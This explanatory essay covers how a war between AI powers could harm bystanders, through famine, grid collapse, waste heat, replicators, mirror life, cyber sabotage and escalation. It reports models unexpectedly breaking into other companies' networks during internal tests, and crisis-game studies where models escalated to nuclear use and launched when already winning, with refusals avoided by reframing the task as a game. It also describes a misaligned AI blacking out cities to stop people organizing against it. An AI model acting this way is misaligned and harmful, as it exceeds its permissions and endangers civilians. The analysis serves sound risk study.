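A nuclear war might cause famine even in countries that took no part in it. Bombs dropped on cities could start firestorms that lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail. The best-known estimates of the resulting famine are from Xia and colleagues (2022), which *Extinction of the human species* summarizes as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

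To reach these figures, the team put different amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to simulate crops and fisheries.

| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
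| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these scenarios, famine kills 9 to 15 times as many people as the bombs do. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, eat their stores in the first year, and give people half of the grain now fed to animals. It also assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives everyone else nothing, and that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places.

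Much of the death toll depends on how people would share the remaining food. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none and people ate all the grain now fed to animals. With 150 million tonnes, sharing could not prevent famine, because crop production would fall by about 90% in the worst years. ALLFED reports that moving hardier crops to new areas could roughly double food production in those years, but only to about a fifth of its normal level. It also estimates that deep frost could freeze the water pipes of more than 2 billion people.

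*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided over whether there would be that much soot. *Extinction of the human species* notes that Reisner and colleagues predict fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the consequences would be milder. The disagreement is partly about how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody can test at full scale.

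*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, concluded that precise estimates for any particular war are not possible, because data and tested models are lacking and there are large uncertainties at every step between an explosion and a famine. These include what would burn, how much soot rain would remove, how crops would react to sudden cold, and how people would behave. Errors at each step carry over into the next. The review ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout.

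The review also recommended modeling more realistic wars. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number behind the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths. At the report's launch, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That advice is sensible for planning, but an automated arms industry might build far larger arsenals than today's. The famine figures are best read as estimates for a war in which the soot reaches the stratosphere and countries stop trading and do little to adapt, not as forecasts for every nuclear war.

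### What AI could change

AI could make it easier to attack many systems at once. Ukraine survived its blackouts partly because Poland and Germany still had power. If cyberattacks and drones disabled grids, ports, banks and telephone networks on several continents in the same week, there might be no country able to send spare parts. If the whole world suffered Iraq's death rate of 1991, about 50 million people would die in a year. The toll could be much higher, because Iraq still got some outside help.

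Damage also spreads beyond what an attacker hits. ALLFED estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but reduce industrial output by 25%, because factories would lose their suppliers. The OPEC Fund (2026) cites an estimate that a failure of digital services can affect up to ten times as many people as the disaster that caused it. A superintelligence could presumably work out which few parts of the economy would bring down the most others if they failed, and use that knowledge either to attack those parts or to protect them.

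Automation would make people more vulnerable if they forgot how to do the work themselves. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand. That would be harder in a country where AI had run the substations for twenty years. Farms, pharmacies and water treatment plants would also be harder to run by hand, and if the same AI ran all of them, an attack on it would stop them all at once. There are already warning signs, such as the failure of Amazon's cloud computing service in October 2025, which affected over 1,000 companies and millions of people (Allianz Commercial, 2026). Nobody starved, because the service soon came back and most of the physical economy could manage without it.

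Faster repair is the best reason for optimism. If a war destroyed 1,000 large transformers and the surviving factories could deliver 20 a month, replacing them all would take just over four years. If automated factories doubled their output every six months, it would take about 17 months, and if they doubled it every month, about five. Robots could also lay pipes, drive food trucks and build plants that make food from natural gas or carbon dioxide. But people need water within days, so even a very fast industrial recovery would come too late for many of them unless the country had spare parts and generators in storage. The owner of the factories would also have to put civilian needs ahead of weapons production.

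An AI power would have a reason to repair the public grid if its own data centers and factories ran on it. But that dependence would also give its enemy a military reason to destroy the grid. Even after repairs, the AI power could ration electricity in favor of its computers, which might leave people with none.

If both sides had built their own power stations, with hardened lines and years of fuel, the public grid would matter less to either of them. An enemy trying to win by destroying machines would gain little from blacking out cities, so civilians would be less likely to lose power by accident. But an enemy trying to coerce voters, or a misaligned AI trying to stop people from organizing against it, could black out cities without fear of losing its own power in retaliation. A government that had moved its army off the public grid might also be slow to repair it, so civilians might wait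 much longer to get power back.

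## Could the biosphere become a battlefield?

The biosphere is the layer of air, water, soil and living things that people depend on. Nobody knows how to rebuild a climate or a food chain, whereas engineers can rebuild a power grid in a few years. Nuclear winter is the best-studied way for a war to damage the biosphere worldwide, but a war between AI powers could do so in other ways. One side might attack the environment on purpose, its factories might heat or poison the planet as a side effect, or it might release machines or organisms that copy themselves faster than anyone can destroy them.

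People need oxygen, crops and a narrow range of temperatures. Several hours in saturated air at 35°C can kill a healthy adult, because sweat no longer evaporates. Machines need electricity, raw materials and some way to get rid of heat. One of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman shows how this difference could kill people even without a war. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so the robots that run the economy cover farmland with panels. Pollution that is toxic to people builds up because it doesn't harm machines, and most of the remaining humans die within a few years.

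Machines share some needs with people. Smoke and dust dim solar panels, salt corrodes metal, and data centers are harder to cool in hot weather.

### Herbicides, clouds and oil wells

Between 1962 and 1971 American aircraft sprayed more than 70 million liters of herbicide over South Vietnam, to deprive guerrillas of cover and destroy the crops that fed them. The spraying killed large areas of mangrove forest and left dioxin, a long-lived poison, in the soil. From 1967 the United States also seeded clouds to increase rainfall over North Vietnam's supply routes, though nobody could tell how much extra rain this produced.

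In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and firefighters didn't put out the last one until November. Some scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon. The smoke blackened the sky and cooled parts of the Gulf by several degrees. But most of it stayed in the lowest few kilometers of the atmosphere, where rain could wash it out, and the climate elsewhere hardly changed.

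These attacks did terrible damage to whole regions but did not threaten life in the rest of the world. Controlling the weather on a larger scale would be very difficult. A typical hurricane releases about 600 terawatts of heat as its water vapor condenses, roughly 30 times the power humanity uses. An attacker couldn't supply that much power, so it would have to find a place where a small push made a large difference. A superintelligence might be better at finding such places, but small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly that it might not be able to predict where the storm would go. The older methods are more worrying because an army with millions of cheap drones could burn or poison crops and forests across a continent without any new science.

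### What the ENMOD treaty bans

According to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*, the US government renounced changing the climate for hostile purposes in July 1972, even if doing so later became feasible. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty on the subject, known as ENMOD, in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Countries began signing it in 1977.

The International Committee of the Red Cross fact sheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) sets out what counts as a violation. The use must be hostile, it must harm another member state, and its effects must be widespread, long-lasting or severe. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometers, and "long-lasting" means months or about a season. The effects need to meet only one of these three thresholds, so the treaty could cover quite small attacks. In 1992 the members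 agreed that it covers herbicides when their use meets the same conditions.

The main gap is that ENMOD applies only to "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". Setting fire to an oil well is arguably arson rather than manipulation of a natural process, and Iraq had never ratified the treaty. Jarose argues in *A Sleeping Giant?* that a careful reading of the text and its drafting history could make ENMOD a stronger limit on intentional damage.

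Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, covers any method of warfare, and military necessity is no excuse for breaking it. But it bans environmental damage only if the damage is widespread, long-term and severe, all three together, and lawyers usually take "long-term" to mean decades. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

Neither treaty was written with AI powers in mind. Heat from an arms industry isn't a deliberate manipulation of nature, so ENMOD probably wouldn't cover it. An AI that fights for itself also can't join a treaty between states. An ENMOD member can complain to the UN Security Council, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto a response. Members have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes.

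### How much heat could an arms race produce?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how much of this heat a planet could take and stay habitable. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square meters, that is 0.04 watts per square meter. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, so waste heat adds little to global warming today.

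Waste heat would matter if energy use kept doubling. Roughly 510 terawatts of non-solar power, such as nuclear power, would add 1 watt of heat per square meter, averaged over Earth's surface. That is 25 times today's energy use, or just under five doublings. If energy use doubled every year, as Binder estimates for the output of a fully automated economy, the world would reach that level in less than five years. Binder expects a slower start, with electricity generation taking about six years to double twice, so nine years is more realistic. A single country that began with America's energy use, about 3 terawatts, would need just over seven doublings to reach 510 terawatts.

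Balbi and Lingam convert heat into warming with the formula

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Here *T₀* is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter), *A* is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3), and *Q* is the added heat. An extra 1 watt per square meter warms the Earth by about 0.3°C.

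The next table shows that result, followed by three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam consider dangerous.

| Warming | Non-solar power needed | Doublings from today | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 510 terawatts | Just under 5 | Small next to current global warming |
| 6°C | 10,000 terawatts | 9 | Collapse of biodiversity |
| 12°C | 22,000 terawatts | 10 | Much of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals |
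| 42°C | 88,000 terawatts | 12 | The planet starts to lose its oceans |

The formula assumes that the heat spreads evenly, that the planet has had time to reach its new temperature, and that the atmosphere stays the same. But a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. If the Earth responded to waste heat as it does to greenhouse gases, 1 watt per square meter would eventually cause about 0.8°C of warming, and the dangerous levels would arrive one or two doublings sooner.

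Heat would also build up near the factories first. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* estimates that waste heat adds 0.39 watts per square meter over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, far more than the global average. In one scenario for 2100, this heat warms continents by 0.4–0.9°C.

Carbon dioxide would be a much bigger problem than heat if the new industry ran on coal and gas. At today's emissions per unit of fossil energy, 510 terawatts would release more than 1,100 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year. By the usual rule that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, that would add around half a degree every year.

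Solar power would add less heat because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that panels would collect. Panels warm the planet mainly by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam find that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add only 30% as much heat as the power they produced. Real panels add more heat for the same power. If they turned a fifth of the light into electricity and stood on ground as reflective as the Earth on average, they would add about one and a half times as much heat as electricity. That is still less than a nuclear power station, which produces about three times as much heat as electricity. Panels on dark ground or at sea would add very little heat.

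Solar power needs space, though. If panels produced an average of 40 watts per square meter, generating 510 terawatts would require nearly 13 million square kilometers of them, about four-fifths of the area of the world's cropland. An AI power that cared about people could put its panels in deserts and at sea, but one that didn't might prefer farmland because it is flat and already has roads.

Moving industry into space would solve both problems as long as the energy stayed there, because sending extra power back to Earth would heat the planet again. At first, though, the factories that built the rockets would still be on the ground, and the disadvantage of delay described earlier would discourage a warring power from waiting until it could expand into space.

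A war probably wouldn't need anything like 510 terawatts. If a country made a billion 10-kilogram drones a year, and each kilogram took a gigajoule to manufacture, which is a generous allowance, production would take about 0.3 terawatts, or less than 2% of the energy people use now. Only a long race to expand industry and computing would produce dangerous amounts of heat, and the fighting might destroy factories long before nine doublings. The oceans would also delay the warming. At 10,000 terawatts, heating just their top 100 meters by 6°C would take about three years, even if none of the heat escaped.

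An AI's industry might boil the oceans, as Redwood Research suggests, but only at a much later stage. Boiling them away in one year would take more than 100 million terawatts, or about 22 doublings of today's power use. People outside shelters would die long before that. Even the early doublings could kill people by poisoning water or taking farmland, so heat probably wouldn't be the first danger to bystanders.

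### Machines that eat living things

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might turn the biosphere to dust in days, an idea that became known as "gray goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examined how fast such machines, or replicators, could consume all life.

If nothing slowed the replicators down, the time they would need to grow from a mass of *M₀* to a mass of *M* would be

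t = τ ln(M / M₀)

where *τ* is the time one replicator takes to copy itself. Freitas estimates that the simplest plausible one would have about 70 million atoms and a copying time of about 100 seconds. A single replicator could then turn all the carbon in living things into copies of itself in about 76 copying times, or just over two hours.

Several things would slow them down. From one starting point, the wind would need about a month to spread them around the world. Existing designs contain much more sulfur than living things do, and collecting it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. Heat is a tighter limit still. Freitas calculates the shortest possible time for the final doubling as

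t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here *E* is the heat that the doubling releases. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature *T* (*R* is its radius, *ε* measures how well its surface radiates, and *σ* is a physical constant), and *P* is the heat it gets from the Sun. If building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, *E* is about 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer could radiate about 10,000 extra terawatts, so the final doubling would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter. If they heated it to the boiling point of water, which would also boil their food, the doubling could take as little as 12 days.

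Freitas concludes that satellites could detect the heat from replicators early enough for defenders to act. He recommends constant infrared monitoring of the Earth, research on defenses, and a moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. Very slow replicators would give off little heat, but living things might regrow as fast as the replicators ate them.

This is reassuring about a world with careful police, but less so about a war, in which satellites would be early targets and heat from wartime factories could hide the replicators' own. Freitas also describes an airborne version that would need only air and sunlight. It could darken the sky in two days, going from 1% dimming to complete darkness in about the last three and a half hours. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Freitas, Finney (2000) doubts that anyone could build such a machine, because it would have to consist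 entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and most large designs need other elements.

A more basic reason for doubt is that nobody has built a replicator of this kind or has a complete design for one. Bacteria have had billions of years to evolve, but none can eat everything from wood to bone. Freitas and Merkle (2004) add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that real replicators would probably wear out after a limited number of copies. Freitas thinks they are very unlikely to appear by accident and would take a long, deliberate effort. A superintelligence at war might make that effort, but nobody can estimate how long it would take. His calculations are useful as limits on the machines' speed if such machines are possible, but they are not evidence that the machines are possible.

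### Mirror life

Bacteria already copy themselves, so a dangerous new organism may be easier to make than a replicating machine. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The group had 38 members in nine countries, according to the genomics institute JCVI, and published a 300-page technical report supporting the warning. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that immune systems, which recognize molecules partly by their shape, might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them.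 Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants, with no obvious way to remove them from the wild.

Some of the scientists had spent years working toward such organisms. As far as the two authors know, everyone who had that goal has given it up. Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life doesn't exist yet, but that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years.

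Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes the materials scientist Richard Robinson, who calls a working mirror bacterium "an enormous leap" from current chemistry and says nobody knows whether one could survive outside carefully controlled conditions. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, the chemical biologist Ratmir Derda points out that the human body can already detect mirror-image sugars. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules, wants people to distinguish this work from organisms that may never exist, and argues that it could speed up drug discovery. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) calls for the two sides to settle their differences.

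These objections make a disaster less certain, but they don't rule one out. Detecting a few mirror-image sugars is much easier than fighting off a whole bacterium. Since nobody can safely test the worst case, the scientists' caution seems right.

Mirror bacteria, like other germs that an attacker can't contain, would be a poor weapon for winning a war. The two authors find it hard to imagine anyone wanting such a weapon, except perhaps an extremist group. That is a sensible view of human attackers, but an AI that no longer needed living things would not have the same reason to avoid using them.

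### Who would hold back?

Governments have the clearest reason for restraint, because their leaders need the biosphere too. This protects well against mirror life but less well against industrial damage, because one more power station warms the whole planet only slightly, while the country that builds it gets all of the power. Companies and armed groups also depend on the biosphere, but a few people have wanted to destroy the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

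A misaligned AI would need the biosphere for as long as it needed human workers. After that, it would mainly care about damage to its machines, and warming might do them little harm. The highest possible efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − *T_C* / *T_H*, where *T_C* is the temperature of its surroundings and *T_H* is the temperature of its heat source, both in kelvin. Warming of 12°C could make much of the Earth deadly for people, but it would lower this limit only from 52% to 50% for a power station with a heat source at 600 kelvin.

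Some weapons would threaten machines as well as living things. Dust that blocked the Sun would cut off solar power, and Freitas warns that simple replicators might eat rubber tires, asphalt and the insulation on electrical wiring. Two AI powers could agree to ban such replicators just to protect their own equipment, and people would benefit. They would have no such shared interest in banning a disease, because it would not damage machines.

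An AI that valued people would try hard to protect the biosphere, but a rival could then exploit that concern by threatening ecological ruin.

### Living in sealed habitats

People might survive a ruined biosphere by making their own air and food indoors. The best-known trial is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass and steel complex in Arizona with farm plots, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. Eight people moved in in September 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew most of their own food, but they were often hungry and lost a lot of weight. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it, and the concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the plants needed. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more.

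Later projects have done better. In 2017 and 2018, student volunteers in Beijing spent a total of 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory that recycled nearly all of its air and water. But the students took turns inside, and the laboratory got its electricity and equipment from the city around it.

Biosphere 2 covered about 1.3 hectares. At eight people per complex, housing a million people would take 125,000 complexes that size, with a total area about the size of Greater London. Housing 8 billion people would take nearly 13 million square kilometers.

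Sunlight might not be available, and the crops would then need lamps. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 1% of the light into food and lamps turn half of their electricity into light, feeding one person takes 20 kilowatts. Feeding a million people would take the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. Feeding everyone alive this way would take 160 terawatts, eight times what humanity uses now. Making food from gas with microbes would take much less power.

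A fully automated industry could probably build habitats for millions of people, and eventually for billions if a war left it free to do so. On a much hotter Earth, the habitats would need constant cooling, and a power failure could kill everyone inside within days. If mirror bacteria had spread, the air outside might look normal, but a single leak could let in an infection that nobody could treat.

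People living behind sealed walls would also need a working industry to replace pumps, lamps and filters as they wore out. If an AI power owned that industry, the residents would depend on that power for spare parts for as long as they lived there.

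## Could a war between AI powers stay limited?

Rivals that could ruin the biosphere might still choose not to. In a limited war, the parties choose not to use certain weapons or attack certain targets or territory, although they could. In a proxy war, they arm or pay other people to fight, usually in someone else's country. In a cyber-only war, they attack each other's computer systems but send no missiles or troops.

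The Korean War of 1950–1953 shows that limits can hold without a treaty. The United States did not use its nuclear weapons. American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities but generally left bases in China alone, and China did not attack American bases in Japan. Soviet pilots secretly flew for the North. American officials found out and kept quiet, partly because angry voters might have demanded a wider war.

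### How limits hold

Schelling explained such limits with a guessing game. Two people each pick a positive whole number without conferring, and they win a prize if the numbers match. Most people choose 1, because it stands out and they expect the other player to see that too. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Enemies who can't negotiate may likewise settle on a limit such as a coastline, a border or a rule against using any nuclear weapon. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein quotes Schelling's example of an island. An army that gives up part of an island has no obvious place to stop retreating before the water's edge, which both sides can recognize as a limit.

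Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a game, with payoffs measured as shares of what is at stake.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a limited war** | 0.4 each | A 0, B 0.3 |
| **A fights a total war** | A 0.3, B 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone does worst. If the chance that B will hold back is *q*, A can expect 0.4*q* from holding back and 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) from waging total war, so A should hold back only if *q* is above 50%. A focal point helps by making each side more confident about what the other will do.

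The limit becomes more fragile as surprise attacks become more rewarding. If a new weapon raised the payoff for attacking a restrained enemy from 0.3 to 0.38, A would have to be at least 83% sure that B would hold back before it made sense for A to do the same. At 0.4 or more, A would do better with total war whatever it expected B to do.

Fear of retaliation favors limits, because an attacker that expects to lose its own cities gains less from destroying the enemy's. Bargaining does too, because a side fighting for better peace terms needs an enemy with something left to lose and someone in charge who can agree to a deal. But the problems that prevent rivals from settling without a war, such as bluffing and promises nobody can trust, also make it hard to agree on limits. An AI power that expected victory to give it permanent control of everything would also have little interest in better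 terms.

### Would AIs and people recognize the same limits?

Goldstein argues that a war between AIs and humanity would lack many of the focal points that have limited human wars. The paper covers only AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, not vastly stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain.

Schelling thought that a limit on war worked better if each side could answer a violation in kind. States at war can spare each other's civilians because both have civilians. An AI side may have none, since any of its systems could join the fighting, and it might have no farms or homes either, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Biological weapons would not hurt it, and nuclear weapons might be no worse for it than other bombs, so the usual limits on these weapons would protect only people. Its data centers might also be inside human cities, where people couldn't attack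 them without killing their own civilians.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetries. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate. People could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. Goldstein also borrows the idea of a "price list", which the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. Goldstein's version would match each human city with a particular cluster of computers, so the AIs would know what they would lose if they destroyed the city.

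One reader of an online introduction to Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that there would be one human side and one AI side. Goldstein replied that a war requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader had always pictured an AI disaster as something like an earthquake, which nobody can negotiate with. This objection is harder to answer, because if an AI doesn't respond to threats or offers, conceding territory such as Antarctica won't limit the war.

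Goldstein may also overstate the extent to which AIs would lack human focal points. An AI that learned from human writing would know about coastlines, borders and the long avoidance of nuclear war, and could predict that people would notice them. But even if it recognized every human focal point, it might see no reason to stop escalating at any of them.

Two AI powers would both have data centers, power stations and factories, so each could answer an attack in kind. If they were trained similarly, each might also be good at guessing where the other would stop. But the limits they settled on would protect what they both valued, such as chip factories. Those limits might not protect farmland or rule out pathogens unless at least one side cared about people and could get the other to respect that.

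### Have states held back in cyberspace?

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness looked for cyberattacks between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found them in only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals, and the attacks were mostly minor. They concluded that states were showing restraint. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov later compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. They found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and got a similar result for Syria.

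These findings have two possible explanations. States may have chosen not to do much more damage, perhaps because they feared retaliation or wanted to keep spying through the same security holes. Or they may have been unable to do much more. Breaking a particular system at a particular moment takes months of preparation, and the attack often reveals the hole, which the victim then repairs. A state already at war can simply bomb a power station instead of hacking it.

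AI would weaken the limits set by the difficulty of cyberattacks. If an AI could find new security holes quickly, an attacker would lose little by using one and thereby revealing it. There are early signs of this. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an Iran-linked user of Anthropic's Claude who built a system for tracking American naval forces from public information and had the model research weaknesses in ships' communications and control systems. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair security holes, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

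Fear of retaliation would probably still restrain states, since both sides would have hospitals and power grids to lose. It would restrain them less if the victim couldn't tell who attacked, or if nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. In a crisis, a government might mistake a break-in like that for a deliberate attack.

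Cyberattacks can also spread across borders. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread around the world, shut down computers at the shipping company Maersk and caused about $10 billion in damage. A cyber-only war could therefore hurt countries that neither side meant to attack. The old data are a weak guide to how far such a war would go, because they come from a time when cyberattacks were harder to carry out.

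### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to stop any country from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state that raced for dominance would expect its rivals to disable its AI project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

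The first two columns below follow their ladder of possible attacks. The last is a rough judgment of how each step would affect bystanders.

| Step | What a rival might do | Danger to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Read developers' messages or hack their phones | Very small |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt a model during training, or make its chips fail more often | Small, unless people rely on the model |
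| Open cyberattack | Disable a data center or the power plant that supplies it | Blackouts, if homes use the same plant |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data center or power plant | Deaths among workers and neighbors |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centers, or threaten targets unrelated to AI | Anything up to total war |

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of an invasion. They recommend building large data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI inspectors might eventually check a facility and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. These are good ideas for protecting bystanders even if the deterrent fails.

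Critics have disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for example, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival may not know how close an AI project is to success, and governments haven't agreed on what would justify attacking one. Sabotage might also only delay the project. A state that expected to lose its data centers could spread the work across many hidden sites or rush to finish.

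Another danger is that a government may not know why its system failed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training often goes wrong by itself, which gives saboteurs cover. For the same reason, a government might blame a rival for an ordinary software bug and retaliate. Such mistakes would matter most in moving from cyberattacks to bombs, because that is when people would start to die.

During the war with Iran in March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to the company. The strikes show that commercial data centers are vulnerable in a war, but they don't test MAIM, because the attackers were not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence and the war had already begun.

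### Language models in crisis games

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested whether language models respect limits by having eight copies of the same model each lead an invented country for 14 simulated days. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and for no clear reason, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models were much weaker than today's, but researchers have since run similar experiments with newer ones.

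In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

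At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones for battlefield use, in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, including threats. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks to that level.

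All three models described the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a special threshold, but they usually crossed it and treated all-out war as the more serious line. This fits the suspicion that an AI could recognize a limit that humans treat as a natural stopping point without respecting it. Playing against a copy of itself didn't guarantee that a model would show restraint either. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, while in one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

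GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines may not fully explain this difference, because Payne's games with deadlines also had different stories. Even with a deadline, GPT-5.2 tried to avoid population centers, whereas Gemini once threatened to launch everything at the other side's cities.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far more restraint. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

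The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five answers. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time, on average) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

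The two studies probably differ so much because they put the models in different positions. Payne's models had an opponent, a contest to win and, in some games, a leader described as willing to take risks. Jensen and colleagues asked their models for advice once and didn't show them what happened next.

Neither experiment shows what a model would do if it had no reason to fear retaliation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested this with nine models. Each advised a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, on the last move of a game it was supposed to win. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. The table gives the share of English runs in which each of five models launched.

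| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other four models also launched in most runs, even when they were winning. Claude Sonnet's launch rate when winning fell from 40% to zero when Touchent put the question in Japanese, and its reasoning began to include the moral consequences and the lives lost. Touchent presented the task as a board game with an imaginary resource called "oranium" because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model that launches in the game may still refuse in a real war.

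These experiments are weak evidence about superintelligence, and newer models may behave differently. The experiments are better evidence that training has not yet made language models reliably restrained, since a deadline or a change of language could undo their restraint. This already matters because armies use these models. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that US commands have used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

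### Flash wars

Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before people can step in. The name comes from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down about 9%. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour.

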